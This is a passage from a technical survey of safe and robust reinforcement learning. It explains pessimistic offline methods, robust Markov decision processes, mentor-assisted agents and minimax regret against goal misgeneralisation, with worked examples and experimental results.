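Neural networks make penalties like these hard to compute, because the designer needs a trustworthy measure of uncertainty for every action. Kumar and colleagues' method, conservative Q-learning (CQL), puts the pessimism into the training loss instead:

$$\min_Q\; \alpha\Big(\mathbb{E}_{s}\Big[\log\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}\Big] - \mathbb{E}_{s,a}\big[Q(s,a)\big]\Big) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{s,a}\Big[\big(Q(s,a)-y\big)^2\Big].$$

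All the averages are over the record. The logarithm is a smooth version of the maximum, so minimising it pushes down the highest values in each state. The next term pushes the values of recorded actions back up, and the constant $\alpha$ sets the strength of both. The last term is ordinary Q-learning, which fits the values to the targets $y$.

Suppose a state has two recorded actions, equally common and each valued at 1, and a third action that is never recorded but has a learned value of 3. The two conservative terms push the third action's value down with a force of $0.79\alpha$ and each recorded action's value up with a force of $0.39\alpha$. The fitting term pulls the recorded actions' values back towards their targets. The third action has no targets, so its value keeps falling until it is no longer among the highest.

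Kumar and colleagues prove that, for a large enough $\alpha$, the network's estimate of its policy's value is with high probability no higher than the true value. The bound holds for the average over the policy's actions, so the values of individual actions may still be too high. The required $\alpha$ falls as the record grows. They also bound how much worse the learned policy can be than the one that produced the record. The proofs cover only recorded states and assume, for simplicity, that every action appears at least occasionally in each state.

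Pessimism steers an agent away from unfamiliar actions, and sometimes the unfamiliar action is the right one. Rawat shows this by removing every high-mileage replacement from the engine record. The true value of replacing a high-mileage engine is 4.31, but CQL values it at −2.78. It values keeping the engine at 2.00, so the agent keeps running a worn engine. (How far the value falls depends on a technical setting in Rawat's calculation.)

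CQL also has no penalty for unfamiliar states. Its training lowers the values of untried actions in states that the record contains, but Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that the policy may meet other states in use. In *Dealing with the Unknown*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2021) add a second penalty for these states. They train an ensemble to predict the next state, treat disagreement among its predictions as a sign that a state is unfamiliar, and lower the values of such states during training. The agent should then avoid them or return to familiar ones.

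Li and colleagues prove that the resulting values are lower bounds in every state if the rewards and dynamics are known exactly. Once they allow for errors from limited data, the bound holds only within the record, and they say the error outside it cannot be bounded. The second penalty is therefore a sensible heuristic, but it has no guarantee in the states it is meant for.

### A test on pricing data

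Rawat compared several offline methods on a simulated retailer with 20 periods to sell 30 units of perishable stock and ten possible prices. Demand moved among four levels, and each unsold unit cost $2. Every method learned from 500 recorded runs. The results are averages over 20 repetitions.

| Method | Treatment of untried actions | Share of the optimal return |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted Q-iteration | None | 24.7% |
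| Conservative Q-learning | Lowers their values | 92.6% |
| Batch-constrained Q-learning | Excludes rarely recorded actions | 92.0% |
| Implicit Q-learning | Never evaluates them | 91.8% |
| Imitation | Copies the recorded choices | 96.8% |

The gap between 24.7% and about 92% overstates what pessimism contributed. Rawat ran fitted Q-iteration without a target network (a slowly updated copy of the values that steadies training) to expose the overestimation. CQL and implicit Q-learning both had one, and CQL needed it to work well. Rawat also had to tune CQL's $\alpha$, because setting it too high made the agent copy the most common recorded price in most states.

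Imitation outperformed the pessimistic methods because the recorded prices were already close to optimal. Pessimistic methods can do better when the records vary in quality. Kumar and colleagues trained a simulated hopping robot on a mixture of expert and random runs. Imitation scored 10.1 and CQL, a pessimistic method, scored 110.5, on a scale where 100 is expert level.

Rawat also made the recorded prices up to 90% random. CQL and implicit Q-learning stayed near 92%, but batch-constrained Q-learning fell to 25.6%. It excludes actions that are rare compared with the most common one, and no action is rare in a nearly random record. These tests varied the data but not the market, so they do not show how any of the methods performs when demand shifts.

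### Pessimism in a learned world model

An offline agent can also use the record to learn a model of the world, and then practise inside that model. Without a safeguard it will find the places where the model is wrong in its favour. Yu and colleagues' *MOPO* (2020) subtracts a penalty from each simulated reward:

$$\tilde r(s,a) = \hat r(s,a) - \lambda\,u(s,a),$$

where $u$ measures the model's uncertainty. Suppose one route pays 1 per step with an uncertainty of 0.1, and another pays 1.5 with an uncertainty of 0.5. With $\lambda = 2$, the penalised rewards are 0.8 and 0.5, and the agent takes the first route. Kidambi and colleagues' *MOReL* (2020) instead stops the simulation with a low reward as soon as the models in an ensemble disagree too much.

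If the uncertainty measure bounds the model's error, the agent's penalised return is a lower bound on its true return. Ensemble disagreement is not guaranteed to bound that error. Both methods also apply pessimism during training, and the deployed policy doesn't consult the ensemble. The planner by Herremans and colleagues instead applies a similar cut-off at every decision.

In *RAMBO-RL* (2022), Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes obtain pessimism from adversarial training, without a separate penalty. Their method, RAMBO, alternates between updating the policy to increase its return in the world model and updating the model to reduce that return while still predicting the recorded transitions well. Like robust training, RAMBO aims to maximize the worst-case return, but its uncertainty set contains only the world models that fit the recorded data almost as well as the best-fitting one.

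RAMBO uses an adversarial model to find the worst case and produces a pessimistic offline policy, so it belongs to both of the approaches that people usually contrast. The adversarial model can vary its predictions only where the recorded data leave the outcome uncertain. If the data contain 10,000 stops on dry roads, the model must still predict dry-road braking, so RAMBO offers no more protection against ice than an ordinary penalty does.

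### Choosing the degree of pessimism in use

The confidence-conditioned values of Hong and colleagues are learned during training, but the agent sets its degree of pessimism after deployment, so they also make the distinction between the two approaches less clear. The penalty for an action with $n$ recorded tries is proportional to $\sqrt{\log(1/\delta)/n}$, so raising the accepted chance of error $\delta$ from 0.05 to 0.5 roughly halves the penalty.

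In use, the agent compares each setting's values with what actually happens. For every step so far, it checks how far $Q(s,a,\delta)$ was from the reward it received plus the discounted value of the next state. It then favours settings with small errors. (The printed formula favours large errors, presumably because a minus sign is missing.)

In one of Hong and colleagues' experiments, the dynamics changed between training and testing. An agent had to cross a small grid with walls and lava. Its moves went astray 30% of the time in the training data but only 15% of the time in the test, which made short paths near the lava more attractive. With a large $\alpha$, CQL kept to a longer route that was common in the training data. The adaptive agent became less cautious over ten runs and found the best route.

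This is an advantage over a fixed penalty, but the experiment only tested a shift that made the world safer. If an agent's moves began to go astray 60% of the time, it would have to become more cautious, and it might fall into the lava before it had seen enough to adjust.

Hong and colleagues prove that their method's learned values are lower bounds when the agent can keep a separate entry for every state, but they leave open whether this holds for neural networks. On 17 Atari games without a planned shift, the method scored slightly higher than CQL on two datasets (59.1 against 56.9 and 110.1 against 105.7) and had a larger gain on the dataset with the weakest play (77.8 against 65.8). A score of 100 is the level of a standard game-playing agent.

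### An idealised agent with a mentor

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, start from the problem that designers can't list every bad outcome. Their agent keeps learning while it acts and applies its caution at every decision. It considers a very large set of world models, which can include every computable one, and gives each a weight that it updates by Bayes' rule as evidence comes in. At each step it takes the most probable models until their combined weight exceeds $\beta$, and follows the policy that does best in the worst of them:

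$$\pi^\beta = \arg\max_\pi\ \min_{\nu \in \mathcal{M}^\beta} V_\nu^\pi.$$

If three models have weights of 0.90, 0.07 and 0.03, an agent with $\beta = 0.95$ guards against the first two, and one with $\beta = 0.98$ guards against all three.

Such an agent would rarely try anything new, so it can hand a decision to a mentor, either a person or a policy known to be safe. It draws one world model and one model of the mentor at random according to its beliefs, then calculates the mentor's value in that world. It defers if this value exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random margin, or if its own worst-case value is zero.

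Cohen and Hutter prove three things about this agent. Over time its policy becomes at least as good as the mentor's, and the probability that it defers falls to zero. The third result concerns safety. Let $E$ be any event that has never happened. With probability at least

$$1 - \frac{1-\beta}{w(\mu_E)},$$

the agent never causes $E$ for the first time, although the mentor might. Here $w(\mu_E)$ is the initial weight of a model $\mu_E$ that matches the real world until $E$ happens and predicts zero reward forever after.

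The proof uses the fact that $\mu_E$ and the true model make identical predictions until $E$ occurs, so no earlier evidence can favor the true model over $\mu_E$. If $\beta$ is high enough, $\mu_E$ stays in the set, and any action that causes $E$ has a worst-case value of zero. The agent then picks an action with a positive worst-case value or, if there is none, asks the mentor.

The designer doesn't have to describe $E$ or even think of it. When the car meets its first snow, driving at any speed is unprecedented, so for a high enough $\beta$ every action has a worst-case value of zero and the mentor takes over. Once the mentor has driven slowly on snow, driving slowly has a precedent, but driving fast still doesn't. The guarantees for offline learning could not ensure this behaviour.

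The result depends on several assumptions:

- The true environment is among the agent's world models, including any changes it will go through.
- The mentor's policy is among the agent's models of the mentor.
- Real rewards always stay above some positive minimum, so that zero is worse than anything the agent will actually experience.
- A program can recognise $E$ within limits on time and memory tied to those of the world models.

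The guarantee also stops covering an event once it has happened, so a single mistake by the mentor can set a bad precedent. And because the guarantee applies to all new events alike, the agent also avoids those that would be harmless or useful. The agent can still improve on the mentor in familiar ways. If heads gives a reward of 1, tails gives 0.5 and the mentor chooses by flipping a fair coin, the agent learns to choose heads more than half the time.

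This agent can't be run as it stands, because updating the weights of all computable world models and searching for the best worst-case policy is intractable except for very simple sets of models. The performance results hold only in the limit and don't include an estimate of how long the agent needs. Cohen and Hutter note that total regret cannot be bounded in general environments because some mistakes are irreversible. The required $\beta$ can also be very close to 1. If $\mu_E$ starts with a weight of one in a million, a 99% guarantee needs $\beta = 0.99999999$. Letting the mentor make all the decisions for a period can help, since it raises the weight of the true model and, with it, the weight of $\mu_E$.

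### Later guarantees for agents that ask for help

More recent work gives up some of this generality. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024), an agent receives an input at each step and either acts or asks a mentor. It never sees a reward, so it can learn only from the mentor's answers. The payoff $\mu_t$ of an action is the chance of avoiding catastrophe at that step, and the aim is a high overall chance,

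$$\prod_{t=1}^{T} \mu_t.$$

Small risks therefore add up over many steps, as they do for a quantilizer.

The main assumption is local generalisation, which means the mentor's action for one input is almost as good for a similar input. The agent can then reuse the mentor's answer for nearby inputs, and needs to ask again when an input is far from all those it has asked about.

A useful agent must earn reward as well as avoid catastrophe. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) extends the approach to tasks that require both and in which some moves cannot be undone. Its main theorem guarantees high reward, which in these tasks requires competence and safety. The agent needs no prior knowledge of the environment, whereas much earlier work on safe learning assumed that the agent knew in advance which actions were catastrophic. The mentor need not be optimal.

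The drawback is that the regret bound grows exponentially with the number of dimensions used to describe a state, and a camera image has thousands. Dividing each dimension into ten intervals gives 100 regions with two dimensions and ten billion with ten, and the mentor may have to give an answer in each region.

Both results also depend on how the designer measures similarity. The agent has reason to ask the mentor if the measure places a snowy road far from every dry one. If the measure compares only speed and position, the agent treats snowy and dry roads as similar and reuses the mentor's dry-road answer on snow.

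## What can be proved about robust training

Lower bounds and mentors make an agent cautious in situations its own data don't cover. In robust training, the designer first specifies what might change, and the agent acquires all of its caution before deployment.

### The worst environment in a set

The formal model is the robust Markov decision process, which applies the max-min formula given earlier to an uncertainty set $\mathcal{P}$ of possible dynamics. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) describes this as a game in which the agent commits to a policy and an adversary picks the environment.

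Designers often draw the set as everything within some distance of a nominal model $\hat P$, which they estimate from data or take from a simulator:

$$\mathcal{P} = \big\{P : D\big(P(\cdot\mid s,a),\,\hat P(\cdot\mid s,a)\big) \le \epsilon_{s,a} \text{ for all } s,a\big\}.$$

Suppose $D$ is the largest difference in any one probability, and a delivery robot slips on 2% of its bridge crossings in the nominal model. A radius of 0.03 then allows slip rates of up to 5%.

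If the true environment belongs to the set, the robust policy's average return is at least its worst-case return over the set. If the designer builds the set from data using a method that includes the true environment 95% of the time, this guarantee holds with at least 95% probability. As with offline learning, that probability applies only to the environment that produced the data.

### Independence across states

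With an arbitrary set, even finding the worst-case return of one fixed policy can be NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm does it quickly for every large problem. Researchers therefore usually assume that the adversary can choose the dynamics for each state and action separately. The problem then breaks into small pieces, and the robust values satisfy

$$V(s) = \max_a \min_{p \in \mathcal{P}_{s,a}} \sum_{s'} p(s')\big[r(s,a,s') + \gamma V(s')\big].$$

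An algorithm can start from any guess and apply the right-hand side repeatedly. Each application multiplies the error by at most $\gamma$.

Assuming that uncertainty is independent across states lets the adversary make changes that would not happen in reality. A robot's load weighs the same all day, but an independent adversary can make it heavy whenever the robot lifts and light whenever the robot needs grip. In one comparison from *Robust Markov Decision Process* (2018), the same policy had a worst-case return of 35.63 when the uncertainty in different states was linked and 31.51 when it was independent. *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs* (2026) estimates the shared parameters jointly, which makes the policies substantially less conservative and keeps the formal guarantees. Another remedy, known as "lightning does not strike twice", lets the adversary depart from the nominal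 model only a fixed number of times in each run.

The shape of the set of possible environments also affects whether an agent has any reason to learn after deployment. In an example from Grand-Clément, one of two actions leads to a reward and the other to nothing, but the agent doesn't know which. If the set contains only those two environments, the agent should try an action at random and then stick with whichever one gives the reward. If the set also contains every mixture of the two, the adversary picks the environment where each action gives the reward half the time, and the agent has nothing to learn. For sets that are independent across states and include all such mixtures, there is always an optimal policy that ignores the past. An agent following that policy never finds out which environment it is in, like the penalised agent with two slot machines.

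### Training against an opponent

Most tasks have too many states to solve the adversary's problem exactly, so adversarial training replaces the exact minimum with a second learner. This opponent disturbs the agent while it practises. They take turns learning, with the agent changing its policy to raise the return and the opponent changing its disturbances to lower it. In a 2017 version for robots by Pinto and colleagues, described in *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (2026), the opponent applies destabilising forces.

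Hwang and Hong (2023), in *On Practical Robust Reinforcement Learning*, point out that training against an adversary has worked in experiments but is still not well understood in theory. The max-min guarantee holds only if the adversary finds the true worst case. An adversary that searches badly misses some harmful cases, and attackers have found such cases even in adversarially trained Go programs.

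### Average return, worst return and regret

In domain randomisation, the designer fixes a distribution $\Lambda$ over environments, often called levels, and the agent, which faces no opponent, maximises its average return over them. Tobin and colleagues introduced the visual version in 2017. They trained a detector only on synthetic images with random textures, lighting and camera positions, and it located real objects to within about 1.5 cm.

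The theoretical results are less reassuring. According to *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization* (2025), a known bound on the performance lost between simulation and reality grows in proportion to $N^3 \log N$, where $N$ is the number of candidate simulators. Going from 10 simulators to 20 therefore makes the bound about ten times larger.

*SPiDR* (2025) gives an example showing that an action can stay within a limit on harm in simulation but exceed it in reality, however closely the simulators match the real environment. In the example, the more rewarding of two actions is within the limit in every simulator but not in reality. Taking the worst case over the same simulators wouldn't help, because the action is within the limit in all of them.

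A third objective uses regret, which is the return an agent loses in a level compared with the best policy for that level:

$$G(\pi;\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi';\theta) - V(\pi;\theta).$$

Here $V(\pi;\theta)$ is the expected return of policy $\pi$ in level $\theta$. The minimax regret policy is the one whose largest regret over all levels is smallest.

The three objectives give different results in a maze adapted from *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025). A mouse gets a reward of 1 for reaching a piece of cheese. The cheese is in the top-left corner in 99.8% of levels, elsewhere in 0.1%, and behind walls where the mouse can't reach it in the remaining 0.1%.

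| Policy | Average return | Worst return | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always run to the corner | 0.998 | 0 | 1 |
| Run to the cheese | 0.999 | 0 | 0 |
| Stand still | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Only regret clearly separates the three policies. Worst-case return doesn't separate them, because all three score 0 when the cheese is out of reach. The cheese-seeker's average return is only 0.001 higher than the corner-runner's, a difference that imperfect training can easily miss.

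Abdel Sadek and colleagues also trained agents against an adversary that minimised return. For most training mixtures, the cheese was unreachable in about 80% of the levels the adversary stored, compared with about 18% of ordinary corner levels. The agents did badly even in ordinary levels. This weakness should matter less when the agent can manage every environment in the set, for example when a robot's mass varies by a few per cent.

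### Two theorems about the corner

The corner-runner is an example of goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them for the wrong goal. "Reach the corner" is a proxy goal, because it requires the same behaviour as "reach the cheese" in nearly all the training levels.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues call a level non-distinguishing if every policy that is best for the proxy is also best for the true goal. They call it $C$-distinguishing if some policy that is best for the proxy has a true return more than $C$ below the best possible. Distinguishing levels make up a share $\alpha$ of the levels in training and a larger share $\beta$ of those in deployment. Returns lie between 0 and 1, and training may stop at any policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best score on its objective.

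The first theorem concerns average return. If $\alpha \le \varepsilon$, there is a policy $\pi$ that pursues the proxy perfectly in deployment and satisfies both

$$V(\pi;\Lambda_{\text{train}}) \ge \max_{\pi'} V(\pi';\Lambda_{\text{train}}) - \varepsilon$$

and

$$V(\pi;\Lambda_{\text{deploy}}) < \max_{\pi'} V(\pi';\Lambda_{\text{deploy}}) - \beta C.$$

The policy loses nothing in non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 in each distinguishing level, so its average loss in training is at most $\alpha$. If the cheese is outside the corner in 0.1% of training levels, the corner-runner loses at most 0.001 on average, so it counts as nearly optimal with $\varepsilon = 0.01$. If the cheese is outside the corner in every deployment level, the same policy's average loss can be close to 1.

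The second theorem concerns minimax regret. If a policy's worst-case regret is within $\varepsilon$ of the smallest possible, then

$$V(\pi;\Lambda_{\text{deploy}}) \ge \max_{\pi'} V(\pi';\Lambda_{\text{deploy}}) - \varepsilon$$

for any deployment distribution over the same levels. The proof assumes that the agent can see the whole level. Some policy is then best in every level at once, so the smallest possible worst-case regret is zero. A nearly optimal policy therefore has a regret of at most $\varepsilon$ in each level, and so in any mixture of levels. An adversary facing the corner-runner will pick exactly the 0.1% of levels where it fails, and will keep picking them until the agent stops ignoring the cheese.

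The first theorem shows that training on averages may produce a corner-runner, but not that it will. The second nearly restates its own assumption. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also prove that a policy is within $\varepsilon$ of the best under every mixture of levels if and only if its worst-case regret is within $\varepsilon$ of the minimum. Reaching a given $\varepsilon$ is therefore much harder for regret than for average return, and the theorem does not establish whether a training method can do it. If an imperfect adversary's levels always come within $\eta$ of the highest regret, the agent's possible shortfall rises only from $\varepsilon$ to $\varepsilon + \eta$.

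The guarantee can weaken further when the agent sees only part of the level. Suppose some levels hide the cheese behind one of two identical doors, and a wrong choice ends the run. No policy can keep its regret below 0.5 in both versions. Minimax regret then doesn't require regret below 0.5 in any other level, so the mouse may miss the cheese half the time even when it is visible. A refinement that keeps reducing regret in the remaining levels can address this.

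### Experiments in three mazes

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the theory on three maze tasks. They varied the share of distinguishing levels in training from 0.001% to 10%, with 0% and 100% for comparison, and then tested the agents on distinguishing levels.

| Task | Proxy goal | Share of distinguishing levels that domain randomisation needed |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Reach the top-left corner | About 10% |
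| Cheese on a Dish | Reach the dish, which usually holds the cheese | About 1% |
| Keys and Chests | Collect keys, which matter only for opening chests | About 10% |

Below these shares, the agents still moved through the mazes competently but pursued the proxy.

The regret-based methods trained the agent on levels where its return seemed to fall furthest below the best possible return. Prioritised level replay stores 4,096 of these high-regret levels and replays them during training. ACCEL also makes small random edits to stored levels, such as moving a wall. Both methods need an estimate of the best possible return on each level. The practical version used the highest return the agent had achieved there. For comparison, an exact version solved each maze with a graph algorithm.

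In Cheese in the Corner, when 1% of levels were distinguishing, every regret-based method succeeded and domain randomisation failed. ACCEL with exact regret succeeded in all three tasks at every positive share of distinguishing levels, down to one in 100,000. In Cheese on a Dish, most regret-based methods made agents more reliable within 200 million steps than domain randomisation did in 1.5 billion.

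The regret-based methods also had failures. In Keys and Chests, ACCEL with the practical regret estimate did worse than domain randomisation. The test levels had few chests, so the agent rarely got a high return by luck. The estimate of the best possible return was therefore too low, and levels where the agent wasted time on keys appeared to have little regret. Using exact regret fixed the problem, but few real tasks have a program that can compute the best possible return.

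The methods also failed when training contained no distinguishing levels and the edits could not create any. ACCEL succeeded even when training started with none if the designer allowed edits that could move the cheese anywhere, since these edits could create the missing levels.

In Cheese on a Dish, the agent's input showed the dish in six separate layers and the cheese in only one. When the dish also had one layer, even domain randomisation coped fairly well with small shares, so the failures depended partly on which goal was easier to learn. In another experiment, the training levels kept the cheese within a small square around the corner, and the test levels placed it anywhere in the maze. Domain randomisation failed for every size of square, but some regret-based agents still found the cheese. This is slight evidence that agents can pursue the right goal beyond their training levels,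 which the theorem doesn't guarantee, though the mouse, the cheese and the kind of maze all stayed the same.

### When the set is too large

A designer who worries that the uncertainty set leaves something out can enlarge it. *Flexible Near Optimal Policies under Model Uncertainty* (2026) points out that a policy that is safe for a wide set is safe for every set inside it. However, enlarging the set also makes the policy more timid.

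Suppose the delivery robot earns $10 - 100p$ per trip by a short route over the bridge, where $p$ is the slip rate. It earns $5 - 20p$ by a longer route and 0 if it stays at the depot. The robot picks the option with the highest worst-case earnings.

| Highest slip rate in the set | Short route | Long route | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 8 | 4.6 | Short route |
| 5% | 5 | 4 | Short route |
| 10% | 0 | 3 | Long route |
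| 30% | −20 | −1 | Stay at the depot |

If the true slip rate is still 2%, the robot with the widest set gives up 8 on every trip. *On learning racing policies with reinforcement learning* (2025) describes a similar effect from domain randomisation, where more variation made a driving policy more robust but eventually limited its performance. Herremans and colleagues found a similar limit for worst-case planning at deployment. On a simulated hopping robot, their method worked well with radii from 0.045 to 0.075 but did worse at 0.12.

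A badly shaped set can also cause a different problem. One common choice mixes the nominal dynamics with an arbitrary distribution $q$ over next states:

$$P = (1-R)\,\hat P + R\,q, \qquad 0 \le R \le 1.$$

Hwang and Hong object that this lets a drone jump to any state in one step, when a gust could only push it somewhere nearby. The adversary will always choose the worst state in the whole environment, so every action in every state loses the same amount. This constant loss doesn't change which action is best, so the only effect is to multiply the discount factor by $1-R$. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $R = 0.1$, the factor falls to 0.891, and the agent becomes short-sighted rather than careful, looking about 9 steps ahead instead of 100. Hwang and Hong restrict $q$ to states that the drone could reach in one step under the nominal model. The loss then depends on where the drone is, which gives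 it a reason to keep away from obstacles.

### When the change is outside the set

Widening a set makes the listed changes more extreme but doesn't add new kinds of change, such as a locked gate on the bridge. The regret theorem has the same limit, since it covers any change in how often levels occur but not levels missing from the space.

A policy with low regret also isn't necessarily cautious. It achieves low regret by doing the best thing in each level, and nothing in the objective makes it slow down or ask for help in an unfamiliar level. Abdel Sadek and colleagues expect more capable AI systems to be better adversaries, which should help training find or construct rare levels where the agent fails, but the adversary would still need a simulator that can represent those levels.

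It would also need rewards that reliably reflect the true goal in distinguishing levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume such rewards, but acknowledge that real reward functions may be wrong in these unusual cases. If the reward function mistakenly rewarded the mouse for reaching an empty corner, running to the corner would have no measured regret, and the adversary would have no incentive to correct it. Training that improved the agent's skills but left its goal wrong could increase the harm.

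The guarantee doesn't help if no level available before deployment separates the true goal from the proxy, because the corner-runner then has zero regret on every level the adversary can choose. Abdel Sadek and colleagues write that other assumptions may be needed in that case, and point to work on agents that ask an expert when a situation is unfamiliar. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) instead studies agents that can stop when the dynamics change arbitrarily.

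## Experiments with situations absent from training

The proofs for robust training cover only levels the designer can supply or an adversary can build, and most proofs for pessimism assume that the environment still matches the data. Experiments can test agents outside these conditions. Researchers have trained agents on images of digits and then shown them images of clothing, moved the goal in a video game after training, and tested agents trained on fixed records in levels absent from those records.

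### Digits, clothing and letters

The earlier example of a boot among the digits comes from a much larger experiment. Mohammedalamen and colleagues trained 2,000 reward models on 60,000 pictures of handwritten digits. Each model started from a different random point and was trained on the pictures in a different order. They then tested the agent on 10,000 pictures of clothing and 20,800 pictures of letters. The rewards were the same as in the example, including 0.25 for asking for help.

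Their agent does not simply take the minimum prediction. It builds up a policy over 100 rounds, using a method called k-of-N. Each round has three steps:

1. Draw $N$ of the reward models.
2. Calculate how well the current policy would do under each of them, and keep the $k$ models that rate it lowest.
3. Average the predictions of those $k$ models, and raise the probability of actions that would have beaten the current policy.

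A 1-of-20 policy optimizes for the worst of the twenty reward models drawn in each round, so 100 rounds use all 2,000 models. A 10-of-10 policy averages over all ten models it draws, so it isn't pessimistic. The reward models are produced during training, but the pessimistic calculation starts only when the new pictures arrive.

The table gives the share of new pictures for which each agent asked for help.

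| Pictures | Single model | 1-of-20, one picture at a time | 1-of-20, all pictures together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing | About 2% | 89% | 29% |
| Letters | About 1% | 68% | 6% |

When the 1-of-20 policy classified a letter as a digit, the letter usually looked like a digit. The letter o resembles 0, s resembles 5, z resembles 2, and i, l and j resemble 1.

The pessimism reduced performance only slightly on familiar digits. Taking one picture at a time, the 1-of-20 policy named 96.9% of test digits correctly and asked for help with 2.8%, while the 10-of-10 policy named 99.4% correctly and almost never asked. (The paper's main text gives a help rate below 2%, but its detailed results give 2.83%.) The average reward therefore fell only from 0.994 to 0.976. These figures depend on the reward for asking for help. When Mohammedalamen and colleagues raised it to 0.5, cautious agents asked for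 help with almost every new picture, but the 1-of-20 policy also asked for help with 7.6% of familiar digits.

The effect was much weaker when the agent handled all the pictures together. One policy then covers the whole set, and the agent looks for the models that rate this policy lowest on average. The models disagree as much as before, but their disagreements about different pictures can cancel out in the average. Suppose one model predicts 0.9 for answering "7" to a boot and 0.1 for the same answer to a shirt, and another model predicts the reverse. For the boot alone, the worst prediction for "7" is 0.1, so the agent asks for help. For the two pictures together, answering "7" both times averages 0.5 under either model, which beats 0.25, so the agent answers.

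As in robust training, an agent is more cautious when it faces a separate worst case in each state. In the digit task, doing a separate calculation for each picture gave much better results, but the agent has to repeat all 100 rounds every time.

### Why the models agree about help

In the first version of the paper, Mohammedalamen and colleagues attributed the models' agreement about help to a bias toward small weights in training. But the published version lists a weight decay of zero, so training included no explicit penalty on large weights.

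The networks' structure alone may explain the agreement. Each network reduces a picture to 15 numbers and predicts the reward for help as a weighted sum of those numbers plus a constant. The numbers vary from digit to digit, but the reward for help is always 0.25. The only weights that fit all the pictures are therefore zeros, with or without a penalty, unless some combination of the numbers happens to stay the same for every digit.

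The models need enough training data for pessimism to work. In a further experiment, Mohammedalamen and colleagues added random noise to the rewards, so that a model needed many examples to learn that asking for help earns the same reward on average. They trained on 1%, 10% or all of the digits. With 1%, or 600 pictures, pessimism did not make the agent more likely to ask for help with new pictures. With 10%, it had an even stronger effect than with the full set.

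That extra caution also applied to familiar digits. The 1-of-20 policy asked for help with 9.1% of them after training on a tenth of the data, but with only 2.5% after training on all of it. Disagreement therefore did not always indicate novelty. The comparison also varies two things at once, because the models with less data made more passes through it: 10,000 for the smallest set, 1,000 for the middle one and 100 for the full set.

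Ensemble disagreement can produce caution in a new situation. But the amount of disagreement depends on how much data the networks are trained on, how long they are trained, and how wide they are. A designer who changes any of these would have to check again how cautious the agent is.

Models may also be less likely to agree about the safe action in other tasks. Braking is safe on an empty road but unsafe right in front of a lorry. Its reward depends on the situation, so the weights can't all be zero, and the models may disagree about braking as much as about anything else. The models can also agree and be wrong. If they have learned that asking for help always gives a reward of 0.25, they would still predict 0.25 when nobody is there to help.

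### Caution without a fixed safe action

Mohammedalamen and colleagues also tried tasks in which no action is always safe. In one, the agent has no help action. If it names the digit $a$, it earns $a+1$ when it is right and loses $(a+2)/9$ when it is wrong. Answering "0" wins 1 or loses 0.22, while answering "9" wins 10 or loses 1.22. Under blind guessing, every answer has the same average, −0.1, but higher digits are riskier. On images of clothing, the most pessimistic policies chose lower digits on average than policies without pessimism. A novelty detector alone could not have produced this behaviour, because the designer has no safe action to attach to it.

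In another version, help was available only some of the time, and an extra input indicated when. The reward for asking was 0.05 if help was available and -1.22 if it wasn't. With new pictures, pessimistic policies asked for help when it was available and chose low digits when it wasn't. So the reward for the cautious action doesn't have to be constant, at least when it depends on a clear signal that means the same thing in training and at deployment. Accuracy on familiar digits fell more in this version. With help available, the 1-of-20 policy named only 84.1% of them correctly when it took one picture at a time, compared with 99.3% for the 10-of-10 policy.

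The last task requires planning over several steps. A car drives on a two-lane road with a shoulder on each side, at speeds from 0 to 3. It earns 1 for each space it moves forward, loses 2 for each space off the road, and loses twice its speed when it hits an obstacle. Obstacles appear only on the shoulders in training but can also appear on the road in the test.

Policies without pessimism almost always drove at full speed, as they had in training. More pessimistic policies drove more slowly and hit fewer obstacles, at lower speeds. Some of the reward models had generalized the penalty for collisions from the shoulder to the road, and a pessimistic policy gives the most weight to the models that predict the lowest reward.

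This is close to how one would want a car to behave in its first snow, since nobody had told the agent to slow down for obstacles in its lane. But the agent had already encountered obstacles and learned that hitting them brought a low reward. It also planned with exact knowledge of how the car moves, and only the rewards were uncertain. Ice changes how a car moves, and Mohammedalamen and colleagues say that extending the method to uncertain dynamics needs more work.

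### Asking an expert in CoinRun

In the video game CoinRun, an agent runs and jumps through a level to reach a coin. Agents trained with the coin always at the far right run past it when it is somewhere else. They have learned to reach the right-hand wall, much as the mouse in the maze experiments learned to reach the corner.

In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) tested whether such an agent could notice that something was wrong and ask for help. They trained the agent only on ordinary levels and trained an expert on levels with moved coins. In the test, a rule determined at every step whether the agent or the expert would act. They ran each rule on 1,000 levels at many thresholds, so that they could compare rules under which the agent asked for help equally often.

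Five of the rules measured how unsure the agent was about its next action. Under one of them, the agent asked for help when the probability of its most likely action fell below a threshold taken from training. The agent did better with any of the five than it did alone, even when it rarely asked for help, and the five performed about equally well. But asking at random worked significantly better than any of them.

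The reason was that the agent usually asked for help after it had reached the right-hand wall and found no coin there, and rarely when it came to the coin. Random requests probably bring in the expert before the agent has made its mistake.

Trinh and colleagues then tried Deep SVDD, a novelty detector that learns to map familiar inputs close to a single point and treats distance from that point as a sign of novelty. It barely improved on the five earlier rules when applied to the raw image, perhaps because the coin takes up so few pixels. When applied to the agent's internal features (the numbers its network computes just before choosing an action), it did about as well as making requests at random. Its requests came throughout the level, with no apparent connection to the coin.

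To find out how well a rule could do, the researchers also trained two rules directly on the test levels, which a designer normally can't do. Both did far better than all the others. The rule given the raw picture asked for help 11.4% of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The rule given only the agent's internal features asked 6.1% of the time when the coin was present and 13.4% when it was absent. This second rule mostly asked near ledges, where many of the coins happened to be.

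The agent's network therefore seems not to represent the coin at all. Running to the right was always enough in training, so the network could succeed without tracking the coin. This is a serious problem for caution added at deployment, because a check on the agent's internal state can use only what training put there. None of these rules used an ensemble, but agents that had all learned to ignore the coin would probably also agree as they ran past it.

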